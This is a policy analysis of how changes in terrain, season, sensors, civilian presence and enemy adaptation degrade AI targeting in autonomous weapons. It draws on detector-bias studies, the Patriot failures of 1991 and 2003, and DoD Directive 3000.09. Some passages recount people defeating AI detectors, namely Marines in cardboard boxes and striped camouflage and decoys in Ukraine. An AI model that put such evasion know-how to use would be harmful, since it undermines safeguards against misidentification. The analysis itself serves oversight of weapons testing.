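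The army cannot detect such changes of meaning from pictures alone, so it needs to know who drives at night and why, when the harvest and the hunting season fall, what the local police wear, and which militia has changed sides. Patrols, interpreters and local officials may know these things, but their knowledge can go out of date within weeks. Bruun and Bo also warn that collecting such information can mean more surveillance of the population.

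People with access to local knowledge make these mistakes too. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. In the vast majority, people had missed signs that civilians were present or mistaken civilians for combatants. The analysis counts incidents rather than decisions, so it gives no human error rate to compare with a model's. But it shows that having a person confirm each target would not eliminate these mistakes.

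The local knowledge a weapon needs depends on its targets. A tank is a military object by nature, and its status changes only in unusual cases, such as capture, whereas a lorry becomes a target because of how somebody uses it. Bruun and Bo therefore suggest limiting autonomous weapons to uses that do not depend on judging human activity, such as attacks on clearly identifiable military objects in areas without civilians. An army that kept to this limit would still have to check that civilians had not returned.

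### Uneven errors across regions and groups

A new population can also change the error rates themselves, because models recognise some vehicles and people better than others. *BMD-45* (Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures from more than 3,600 street cameras in the Indian city of Bengaluru. Detectors trained on Chinese highway traffic had a mean average precision of 33.6 there, compared with 83.8 for detectors trained on Bengaluru's own traffic. The Chinese data contain no auto-rickshaws, but the gap remained after accounting for missing vehicle types. Camera angles and crowding also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the vehicles.

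Training on data from the right country did not solve the problem. On 3,000 expert-labelled Bengaluru pictures, the best detector trained on Indian dashboard-camera footage scored 46. The best one trained on an Indian set from fixed street cameras scored only 39, although those cameras were more like the ones in the test. Sharma and colleagues blame that set's small size and few camera views. An army that gathered all its local pictures at one checkpoint might also train its model on too few views.

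The size of the gap also depends on the starting model. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) reports that training on Indian street pictures improved detection by up to 31.5 percent over standard pretrained detectors, a much smaller gain than in the Bengaluru comparison.

Similar problems affect aerial images. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), a study by Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army's research laboratory, used images from different regions at the same resolution. Adding artificial images of the new region to the training data improved detection by 4 to 23 percent over training on the old region alone. The study lists vehicle types, road networks, lighting and viewing angle among the possible causes of the gap between regions. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with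 Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) argues that existing test sets cannot separate such causes.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent comparison of detectors on people, tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors were more likely to miss people seen from the side or standing with their legs together. They also missed more people when something hid the lower body than when it hid the head. The effect varied greatly between detectors. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, a hidden ankle raised the share of people missed by nearly 30 percentage points for one detector and by about 6 for the best one.

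These results suggest that a detector developed in European streets might miss more people in places where many wear long robes or work crouched in fields. Khoshkdahan and colleagues did not test this, and a robe hides the legs differently from a parked car. *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (Sedighi Moghaddam, Anvari and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence on dress from a related task, recognising the same person in pictures from different cameras. It reports that models often perform poorly on people in the modest clothing common in Iran, because the usual datasets show mostly Western and East Asian fashion.

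Detection errors also vary with age. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, found that all 24 of the leading detectors of the time missed children more often than adults. Missing a child is an error of the targeting model if the weapon is supposed to break off its attack when it detects people near the target, but not if it only looks for tanks. For a weapon that is supposed to break off, a higher miss rate for children means more attacks with children nearby, and a test in which only adult soldiers played the civilians would not reveal that higher rate.

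Testing a few obvious groups may miss one on which the model does badly. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used software to search for groups of patients on whom a model that looks for enlarged hearts performed unusually well or badly. The model found 98 percent of cases in the best of these groups and 10 percent in the worst. Groups defined by the patients' records differed much less. A search like this will turn up some differences by chance, but 6 of the 17 groups differed significantly in the share of cases found. For a weapon, the worst group might be a kind of trailer common in one province that nobody had thought to test separately.

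### An enemy that looks for the weak point

An enemy looks for whatever makes a targeting model fail and then does more of it, whereas snow falls regardless of how the model performs. The model's average performance is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform against an enemy.

Suppose the army tests the munition equally against ten ways of concealing a tank. The munition finds 98 percent of the tanks concealed in nine of those ways and 20 percent in the tenth, for an average recall of about 90 percent. Once enemy crews discover the tenth way, they will all use it, and recall will drop to 20 percent. The average was correct for a test that used each way equally often, but in war the enemy decides how often each is used.

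Better concealment can also make the munition more dangerous to civilians, because after missing a hidden tank it keeps searching and may dive on a tractor instead. If 1 percent of the objects are tanks and recall falls from 90 to 20 percent, the share of flagged objects that are tanks falls from 31 to 9 percent, even though the false alarm rate has not changed.

A test by DARPA's Squad X programme shows how quickly people can find a weak point in a system built to detect them. The defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts it in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the sensor to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Some moved in unusual ways, while others hid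 behind ordinary objects.

The account comes from a DARPA official and omits how often the system detected people who walked up to it normally that day and how many false alarms it produced. Scharre said that the result did not show what AI could do by 2023, and models have improved greatly since. But the Marines evaded the system without special equipment or any knowledge of the software. Testing on footage held back from the six days would probably not have exposed the weakness, because that footage also showed Marines walking.

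### Paint and decoys in Ukraine

*Zebra Trucks*, Chapple's June 2026 article for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, described Russian military lorries with vivid stripes that might hide them from Ukrainian drones. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) reported that experts thought the paint was meant for software rather than human eyes. A spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence innovation platform, said Russian forces were continuously testing new camouflage and Ukrainian developers were adapting.

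None of these accounts gives detection rates before and after the paint, so they are better evidence of what Russian crews are trying than of whether it works. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) said the effect depends on the sensors and algorithms, and on whether the drones also carry thermal cameras. Brave1 also insists that a person authorises every strike, and an operator who sees a striped lorry on screen may recognise it even if the software does not.

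Decoys exploit the opposite error, because they are non-targets built to be flagged. *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reported on mannequins in November. In December, Defense Express' *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described conspicuous dummy launchers near real equipment that was much better hidden. If there are three dummies for every real launcher and the model flags dummies and real launchers equally often, at most a quarter of its flags will be right. A brigade that mistakes burning dummies for destroyed launchers will think the weapon is working well.

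It is unclear how well decoys work against software. Maurin (2026) suggests in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that a new decoy may succeed during a "window of first exposure", until developers have trained their models on confirmed examples. Maurin served in a command post at Pokrovsk and founded a company that makes decoys, so he has experience and a commercial interest. He says he is proposing the effect on automated classifiers and has not observed it.

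### Can an enemy's adaptation be a trigger?

A trigger for revalidation has to be an event that people can observe and date. "The enemy has adapted" is a poor trigger because it is nearly always true. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, expects any one camouflage paint scheme to work only briefly. In UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), he explains that developers would have to retrain the model on thousands of pictures of the painted vehicles, and the enemy could then change the paint, so they would have to retrain it again. An army that ordered a full retest after every such change might never finish one.

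It could instead watch for particular events. The easiest to observe is the appearance of a new type of vehicle, paint scheme or decoy, because reconnaissance pictures show it. Testers can run the model on those pictures within days and use the result to decide whether a full test is needed. The Russian lorries would have counted as such an event as soon as the first photographs of them appeared.

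The capture of an intact munition is another clear event. The enemy may then be able to test disguises against the model itself, as often as it likes and without losing any vehicles. But some munitions will fail to explode, so the first capture may come early in a war and happen only once for each version of the software. After that, the army should assume the enemy can find the model's weak points, and have its own testers look for them too.

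A run of unexplained misses is closer to what the army wants to know, but harder to detect. If recall is still 90 percent and misses are independent, the chance that the munition misses three particular tanks in a row is one in a thousand. Over a thousand encounters, though, such a run would happen about once by chance. The army also learns of a miss only if something else detected the tank, such as a reconnaissance drone that recorded the same field. Without these independent sightings, the army will notice fewer misses as the enemy's concealment improves.

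The army can respond to a trigger by restricting how the munition is used before doing a full retest. Crews can repaint a lorry faster than developers can collect thousands of pictures and retrain a model. While the developers work, the army could require an operator to confirm each target, or stop using the munition where there are civilian vehicles.

Retraining carries its own risk when the enemy hides by looking like civilians. If enemy troops start to move ammunition in ordinary lorries, retraining the model to find those lorries may lead it to classify ordinary lorries as targets. A test against enemy lorries alone would show only the improvement in recall. To measure how often the model mistakes civilian lorries for targets, testers would also have to include traders' and farmers' lorries, in roughly the numbers found on the roads where the brigade will fight.

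## What happened when the Patriot was used outside its design conditions?

The US Army's Patriot missile system identifies targets using rules that programmers wrote, not a trained model. Investigators can read those rules to work out why the system classified an object as it did. Even so, the Patriot failed in two wars under conditions its designers had not planned for. In 1991 a battery did not engage an incoming missile, which then killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

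### Dhahran, 1991

Engineers designed the Patriot for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound. A battery (a radar with its control station and launchers) would operate in one place for a few hours, then move to avoid detection. In the Gulf War, the Army instead put batteries in permanent positions to stop Scuds, Iraqi ballistic missiles that flew at about five times the speed of sound. The targets were faster and the running times longer than the design assumed, according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

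When the radar detected something that resembled a Scud, the computer used the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be next. The radar then processed only the echoes from the range gate, a small region around that point. If the object appeared there, the computer confirmed it as a Scud and went on tracking it. If not, the computer dropped it as a false detection.

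The system's clock counted tenths of a second from when the crew switched it on. The software multiplied this count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, as one third does in decimal, but the computer stored only 24 bits. Skeel calculated in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which made every computed time about one part in a million too small. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error was 360,000 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.3433 seconds.

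The accumulated rounding error should have been harmless, because the prediction depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times are too small by the same third of a second, subtracting one from the other removes the error. Skeel found that the error remained because programmers had changed the software to handle fast ballistic missiles. They wrote a more accurate conversion routine but did not insert it in all of the about half a dozen places where the program needed it. The computer then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the whole error in the result.

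GAO calculated how far the range gate would shift.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The system lost a Scud once the gate had shifted by half its width, which happened after about 20 hours of running. On 25 February 1991, the battery guarding the air base at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours, so its radar looked almost 700 metres away from the Scud. The battery did not fire, and the missile hit a barracks. *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016) reports that the crew had been expecting the missile because a unit farther forward had tracked it, but their equipment showed no sign of it.

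### Who knew about the running time

The Army had learned of the problem two weeks earlier. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after eight hours of operation. The data came from recorders that Israeli commanders had attached to their Patriots. American commanders had declined to use recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down.

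The office released corrected software on 16 February, but it did not use the Israeli data to work out when a battery would stop tracking Scuds. The calculation is simple. If the shift is 20 percent after 8 hours and grows in proportion to time, it reaches 50 percent, the point at which the battery loses the target, after 20 hours. On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate and told them a correction was coming. It did not say how long was too long, because officials presumed that nobody ran a battery long enough to lose a target. The Dhahran crew must have last started their system no later than 21 February. The new software reached them on 26 February, one day after the attack.

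Running time would have made a good trigger, since it is a single number that a crew can log, and the crew already knew how long their battery had been running. They didn't know that it mattered. The Project Office did, but it assumed that crews restarted their systems often. An order to restart every eight hours would have solved both problems. Restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, and the six batteries around Dhahran could have taken turns.

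By 21 February, then, the Army needed a clearer warning more than another test. A test lasting several days could have helped earlier, when commanders first put batteries in fixed positions. The Army held an endurance test after the war. Programmers also modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and these changes were another possible reason to retest. But a quick check that a freshly started system could track a fast missile would have missed the fault, because the error was close to zero just after startup.

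The clock error explains why the battery did not fire, but a correct clock might not have saved the soldiers, because an interceptor could still have missed. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, reviewed a long public dispute about how well the system had worked. Skeel also noted serious doubts that Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

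### Iraq, 2003

By 2003 the Army had improved the Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles, which was its main task in the invasion of Iraq. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. In *Patriot System Performance*, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, reported that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

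The Patriots also destroyed friendly aircraft in 2 of their 11 engagements, or 18 percent. That was only about one mistaken engagement for every 20,000 friendly sorties. Because real targets were scarce, as with the munition that meets few tanks, a rare error made up a large share of the weapon's attacks.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known Iraqi threat.

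Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio query, should have protected the aircraft. The Tornado's encrypted IFF did not answer, probably because of a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air traffic. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US investigators found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

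Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and fired at it, but nobody was hurt.

Commanders had meanwhile added a safeguard. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* that crews left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before it fired. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires. There was no missile where the computer had sent the interceptor, and the interceptor's seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18, which was on a bombing run near Karbala, according to CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*. The pilot,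 Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

### A restriction that lapsed

The manufacturer adapted the control logic of the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where different kinds of objects are much easier to confuse. Before the Patriot entered service in 1984, Hawley took part in studies that found the mode too unreliable against ordinary aircraft, so the Army at first instructed users not to use it.

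In the Gulf War, Scuds arrived too fast for crews to control each step of an engagement by hand, so the Army turned on the automatic mode. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses. Hawley says that the Army trusted the mode far too much after the war, and that he argued for caution in 1992 without success. The Army had relied on an apparently good combat record in place of a test, but that record was disputed, and the war had involved few of the conditions that would matter in 2003.

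### What could have been a trigger in 2003?

The balance of friendly and enemy traffic was foreseeable. Planners at the coalition's air operations centre knew they would send up thousands of aircraft. They had tactical control of air defence, so they could have required a review of the automatic mode and the missile criteria before the first flight. To test the system for this war, the Army would have needed many friendly aircraft in the air, some with broken IFF, and few or no missiles.

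The battery crew could see a second trigger themselves, because they knew they lacked equipment and codes. Until both arrived, a rule could have required them to get approval over the radio relay before firing in self-defence. That rule would have added risk, because a crew waiting for an answer may lose their radar, and perhaps their lives, to a genuine anti-radiation missile.

More testing would have added little for some of the Patriot's faults, because they were already known. Training exercises had repeatedly shown that the encrypted IFF performed badly, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Operational tests had also shown that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, notes that the Army neither corrected this fault nor taught operators about it. No rule required anyone to correct the fault or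 restrict the weapon before using it again.

The false track is a better argument for new tests. It arose when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, a problem Ding considers hard to discover during development. Scharre (2016) goes further in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, treating the Patriot losses as "normal accidents", which complex, fast-acting systems will eventually produce however carefully people test them. That explanation fits the F/A-18 loss better than the Tornado loss, where most of the weaknesses were visible beforehand. An army that accepts Scharre's argument still has reason to test, but it also needs ways to limit the damage from faults its tests miss.

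The loss of the Tornado was a trigger for revalidation, and commanders responded within days. But their standby rule worked only if everyone remembered what a ready launcher would do in automatic mode. After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. That prevented further mistakes, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission. Hawley says the decision in effect took the Patriot out of the fight, and it was luck that no more missiles came.

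A lasting fix required changes to the software, displays and training, as the Defense Science Board recommended. The Army made some of these changes and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Yet Hawley reported in 2017 that the same kinds of error still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

### How far two cases can be trusted

Investigators wrote about these two cases because people died. No one has counted the batteries that ran outside their design conditions without harm, so the cases cannot show how often doing so leads to disaster. In 2003 the Patriot also did well at engaging missiles, a task its first designers had not intended. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so.

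A changed environment was not the only cause of the Tornado's loss. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors and concluded that a working encrypted IFF would have prevented it. Friendly fire can also have different causes. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that a Navy investigation attributed an American warship's shootdown of a jet to a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. It is too early to draw conclusions from a 2026 friendly-fire incident in Kuwait. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, published while the investigation was under way, reported that most accounts blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot but others blamed a Kuwaiti fighter.

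The right trigger is also easier to name after an accident. Hawley, whose 1992 warning proved accurate, says that specialists in his field can predict what kinds of error an automated system will cause much better than how many there will be or when they will happen.

Some of the remedies would be harder to apply to a trained model. The Patriot's clock error grew at a constant rate, so one measurement was enough to calculate a limit. Engineers could also have narrowed the written criteria for an anti-radiation missile without collecting new pictures. A trained model has no written criteria to narrow. Its accuracy can also fall unevenly, as in Shaya's radar tests, so the army would have to measure that accuracy at many points before setting a limit with similar confidence.

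## What does United States policy require when the environment changes?

No rule required the Army to address the Patriot's known faults before sending the system to a different kind of war in 2003. In November 2012 the Pentagon issued DoD Directive 3000.09, a general policy on weapons that select or home in on targets themselves. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the armed services to watch for changes in a weapon's design or operating environment that call for new tests. For some autonomous weapons, a large enough change also requires new approval from three senior officials, but the directive does not define how large the change must be.

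President Trump ordered an update to the 2023 policy by early September 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to what the policy requires.

### Autonomous or semi-autonomous

The checks a weapon needs depend on how the directive classifies it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, individually or as a specific group. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a type of tank. The munition described earlier, which circles over farmland and dives on any armoured vehicle, is therefore autonomous.

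The same munition could count as semi-autonomous if the brigade used it differently. Suppose a reconnaissance drone finds six tanks on a road and an operator launches the munition at that column. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes munitions that lock on after launch, if crews rely on tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets. Those tactics may work nearly every time on an empty plain but often fail on a road crowded with tractors and refugees' cars. The definition sets no minimum success rate, so the munition could keep its classification in both places.

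The classification matters because a semi-autonomous weapon needs no approval from the senior officials. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons.

### The duty to watch for changes

Section 3 of the directive covers testing of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the Pentagon buys them. Under paragraph 3.d, the service that owns a weapon must arrange monitoring "to identify and address" changes in the weapon's design or operational environment that require more testing. The Pentagon's head of research and its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees realistic testing by users, must help arrange this monitoring.

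The aim of paragraph 3.d is to keep "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will avoid unintended engagements and resist interference by outsiders. This aim does not cover missed targets, so if snow halved the munition's recall without changing its false alarm rate, a programme office might conclude that the paragraph required nothing. That could be a serious mistake where targets are rare, because a larger share of the munition's dives would be at objects other than tanks. The policy still covers poor recall to some extent, because the directive elsewhere requires testing to show that weapons work as expected in realistic environments and against enemies who adapt.

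Paragraph 3.d doesn't specify what to measure, how often to measure it, or whether troops may keep using the weapon during testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is supposed to set standards for collecting data after fielding, and those standards could fill some of these gaps.

### New operating states

Paragraph 3.c is more detailed, but it covers changes to the weapon itself. After a weapon's first operational test, any change requires new verification and testing to show that critical safety features still work. Testers must also look for new operating states. The Department of Defense defines an operating state as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status. For the munition, the states might include searching, locked on, diving and breaking off. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation decides on tailored tests for each new or revised state, and may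 require a new operational test of the whole weapon if the way it moves between states changes.

If the developer added a winter mode, that would be a new operating state. Flying the old software over snow would not create one, because the munition would search, lock on and dive as before, and only its error rates would differ. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a guide for members of Congress, interprets the rule as requiring new tests after any change to a system's operating state, "for example, due to machine learning". This would include a model retrained on pictures of snow, but not an unchanged model used in a new place, which would be covered only by the vaguer duty in paragraph 3.d.

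Counting states makes more sense for software like the Patriot's, in which programmers wrote each mode and the rules for entering it, than for a trained model. A trained model's accuracy can fall sharply while its state stays the same, as the radar networks' did in new scenes.

The directive anticipates that models will need retraining. Tests of weapons with AI must confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new input data. This could help an army whose enemy has just repainted its lorries. But the retrained model is a changed system, so paragraph 3.c applies to it again. If retraining takes three days and the new tests take three months, the army will still wait more than three months to use the retrained model.

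Weapons must also stay within the time, area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" that their commanders intend. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or request operator input. The munition can easily check its clock and position, but it may not be able to detect whether it is still over "open cropland".

### When senior officials must approve a weapon again

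An autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve it before fielding.

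Approval does not automatically extend to later versions. A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, intended environments, intended targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved, "so as to fall outside the scope of what was previously approved" (paragraphs 1.2.c(2) and 4.1.a).

It is unclear whether this applies to an unmodified weapon in a new place. The two paragraphs refer to "modified versions" and to a "variant" of an existing weapon. A strict reader could argue that a new intended environment is enough to make a variant, because the list includes environments along with algorithms. However, the approvals come before development and before fielding, and the directive's flow chart begins with a weapon proposed for one or the other. If a brigade takes munitions it already has from Poland to the Philippines,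 they are neither in development nor new to operational use, so on a narrow reading nobody has to ask the senior officials for approval.

Responsibility would then fall mainly on the combatant commander, the general or admiral in charge of US operations in the region. Paragraph 2.12.a requires these commanders to use weapons in a way consistent with the weapons' design, testing, certification and approval, and with operators' training. A commander who used a munition in the jungle when it had been tested only over summer farmland would arguably break this rule. But commanders can follow the rule only if they know what the tests covered. The directive requires training on a weapon's capabilities and limitations, but it does not require a list of the conditions tested.

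Before a weapon is fielded, the senior officials must also verify that a regime is in place to monitor changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use". This requirement is broader than the monitoring duty that applies to every weapon, but it applies only to weapons that go through senior review. "Data inputs" would cover a new camera, and "use" would cover aircraft that attack from a steeper angle.

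### Exemptions and waivers

Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and engage equipment rather than people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment.

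A Patriot battery guarding an air base against missiles would probably be exempt from the senior officials' approval if its crew could stop an engagement in time. If the Army again sent Patriots to a war with few missiles and thousands of friendly flights, it probably wouldn't need that approval, even though the mix of traffic had changed completely. The general duty to monitor and retest would still apply. Commanders also need specific approval to use an exempt weapon in a way its exemption doesn't cover.

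The service decides for itself whether a weapon is exempt. The directive calls for Pentagon acquisition rules that require the service to document that decision before development and again before fielding. A working group of officials can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only when a service or agency asks.

Paragraph 4.2 lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need" if one of the senior officials involved requests it. The waiver covers the requirements for that review, including the broader monitoring regime, but not the testing duties in section 3. The paragraph sets no time limit. A war in an unexpected place is a likely reason for an urgent request, so the Pentagon may be most inclined to waive the review when the new environment differs most from the test environment.

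### How the five changes fit the wording

The table shows where each kind of change fits in the 2023 text.

| Change | Duty to monitor and retest | New senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Part of the "operational environment" | Listed, as "intended operational environments" |
| Season | Not named, but part of the environment | Not named; depends on how the approval describes the environment |
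| Sensor | A change in design | Not listed, unless the algorithms change too |
| Civilian population | Not named; arguably part of the environment | Not named; arguably part of the environment |
| Adversary | Arguably part of the environment; tests must include enemies who adapt | Listed, as "expected adversarial countermeasures" |

The list of changes that require senior review does not match the evidence on what degrades recognition. It omits new cameras, although a coarser camera can erase the details a model relies on. In practice, developers would often retrain the model for the new camera, and the retraining might count as a change to the algorithms. The text is unclear on this, since one could argue that new parameters leave the algorithm unchanged even if the model then makes quite different mistakes.

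A change of viewing angle, which caused some of the largest losses in the radar tests, is also missing. For weapons that go through senior review, monitoring must cover changes in "use", but a change in use isn't itself a listed reason for a new review.

A change in civilian presence is the hardest to classify. Before development, the senior officials must check that the design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. But if families return to an evacuated district, the terrain, the algorithm and the intended targets all stay the same, so the change is covered only if "environment" includes civilians. An official who takes the word to mean ground and weather could overlook the families' return, even if the munition would now dive mostly at tractors.

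### What the 2023 revision changed

Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24 without imposing major new limits on autonomous weapons. The additions included the flow chart, the working group and several paragraphs of ethical principles. The 2012 version already defined an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention. Its stated purpose was already to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements, according to passages quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

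The ethical principles date from 2020, so they could not have been in the directive's first version. One of them requires military AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses throughout its life. This is the closest the directive comes to the idea of an operating envelope. But the principle applies to AI in general, and the directive does not turn it into a form that someone must fill in for each weapon.

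### Is "substantially" too vague?

The directive sets no threshold for snow cover, temperature or lost accuracy that a programme manager could use to decide whether Finland in January differs substantially from Poland in July. It also does not quantify "sufficient confidence".

The Patriot's history is a good reason to call this a defect. "Substantially" is vague in the same way as the warning about "very long run times" before the Dhahran attack. The service that owns the weapon has to decide what counts as substantial, and it also bears the cost and delay of a new review. Officers have misunderstood much plainer parts of the policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an Army colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office who said in 2021 that a person had to authorise every engagement. The directive, by then more than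 eight years old, had never contained such a rule.

On the other hand, a single policy has to cover missile batteries, ships' defences and small munitions, and no single threshold would suit them all. Even in Shaya's radar tests, equal changes of angle had very different effects. The US government has defended a similar word, "appropriate", in the rule that weapons must allow appropriate levels of human judgment. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it called the word "a flexible term" because no fixed level suits every context. A strict rule might also be unworkable against an enemy who changes camouflage every few weeks, because three busy Pentagon officials would have to review the same weapon repeatedly.

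These are good reasons to keep numbers out of a policy for all weapons, but not out of the approval for a particular weapon. Whether a weapon needs a new review depends on the scope of its earlier approval, so the rule is only as clear as that scope. An approval for "land operations against armour" covers snow, jungle and desert, while one for open cropland from May to September plainly excludes a January deployment.

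The 2023 text does not require an approval to list the tested conditions in this way. If the Pentagon added that requirement, officials would keep their discretion but exercise it before the deployment, with the test results in front of them. At present, a programme office or a commander in the middle of a campaign may have to make the judgment.

### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, as well as annual reviews. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The annual reviews give officials a regular chance to add a missing trigger to the policy, but they are not annual tests of each weapon.

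The memorandum requires national security AI to be both reliable and robust, though it does not mention terrain, season or population. It defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness as keeping up a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". For the munition, reliability might mean 90 percent recall over summer farmland, and robustness might mean that it still doesn't attack barns when it snows. A new directive based on both definitions could lead testers to try weapons outside their operating envelopes as well as inside them. That would be useful, as long as nobody treated a tolerable result over snow as permission to use the weapon there.

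The memorandum also gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, including ways to sustain high-security systems after they enter service. The methods are then to be published only "where appropriate", so they may stay secret.

The update could tighten or loosen the rules. The memorandum calls for "rigorous" testing but also for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. A week after the memorandum appeared, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, Gallego questioned whether the Pentagon could analyse the risks properly in so short a time, and warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and harm civilians. He also said an enemy might deliberately provoke such incidents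 by manipulating weapons the United States had fielded too quickly.

The update may also change which systems the directive covers. CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that assigns targets to many drones, as well as the drones. If the Pentagon agreed, the rules on changed environments would cover that software too. Otherwise, a tested drone could receive its targets in a new theatre from software that nobody had tested there.

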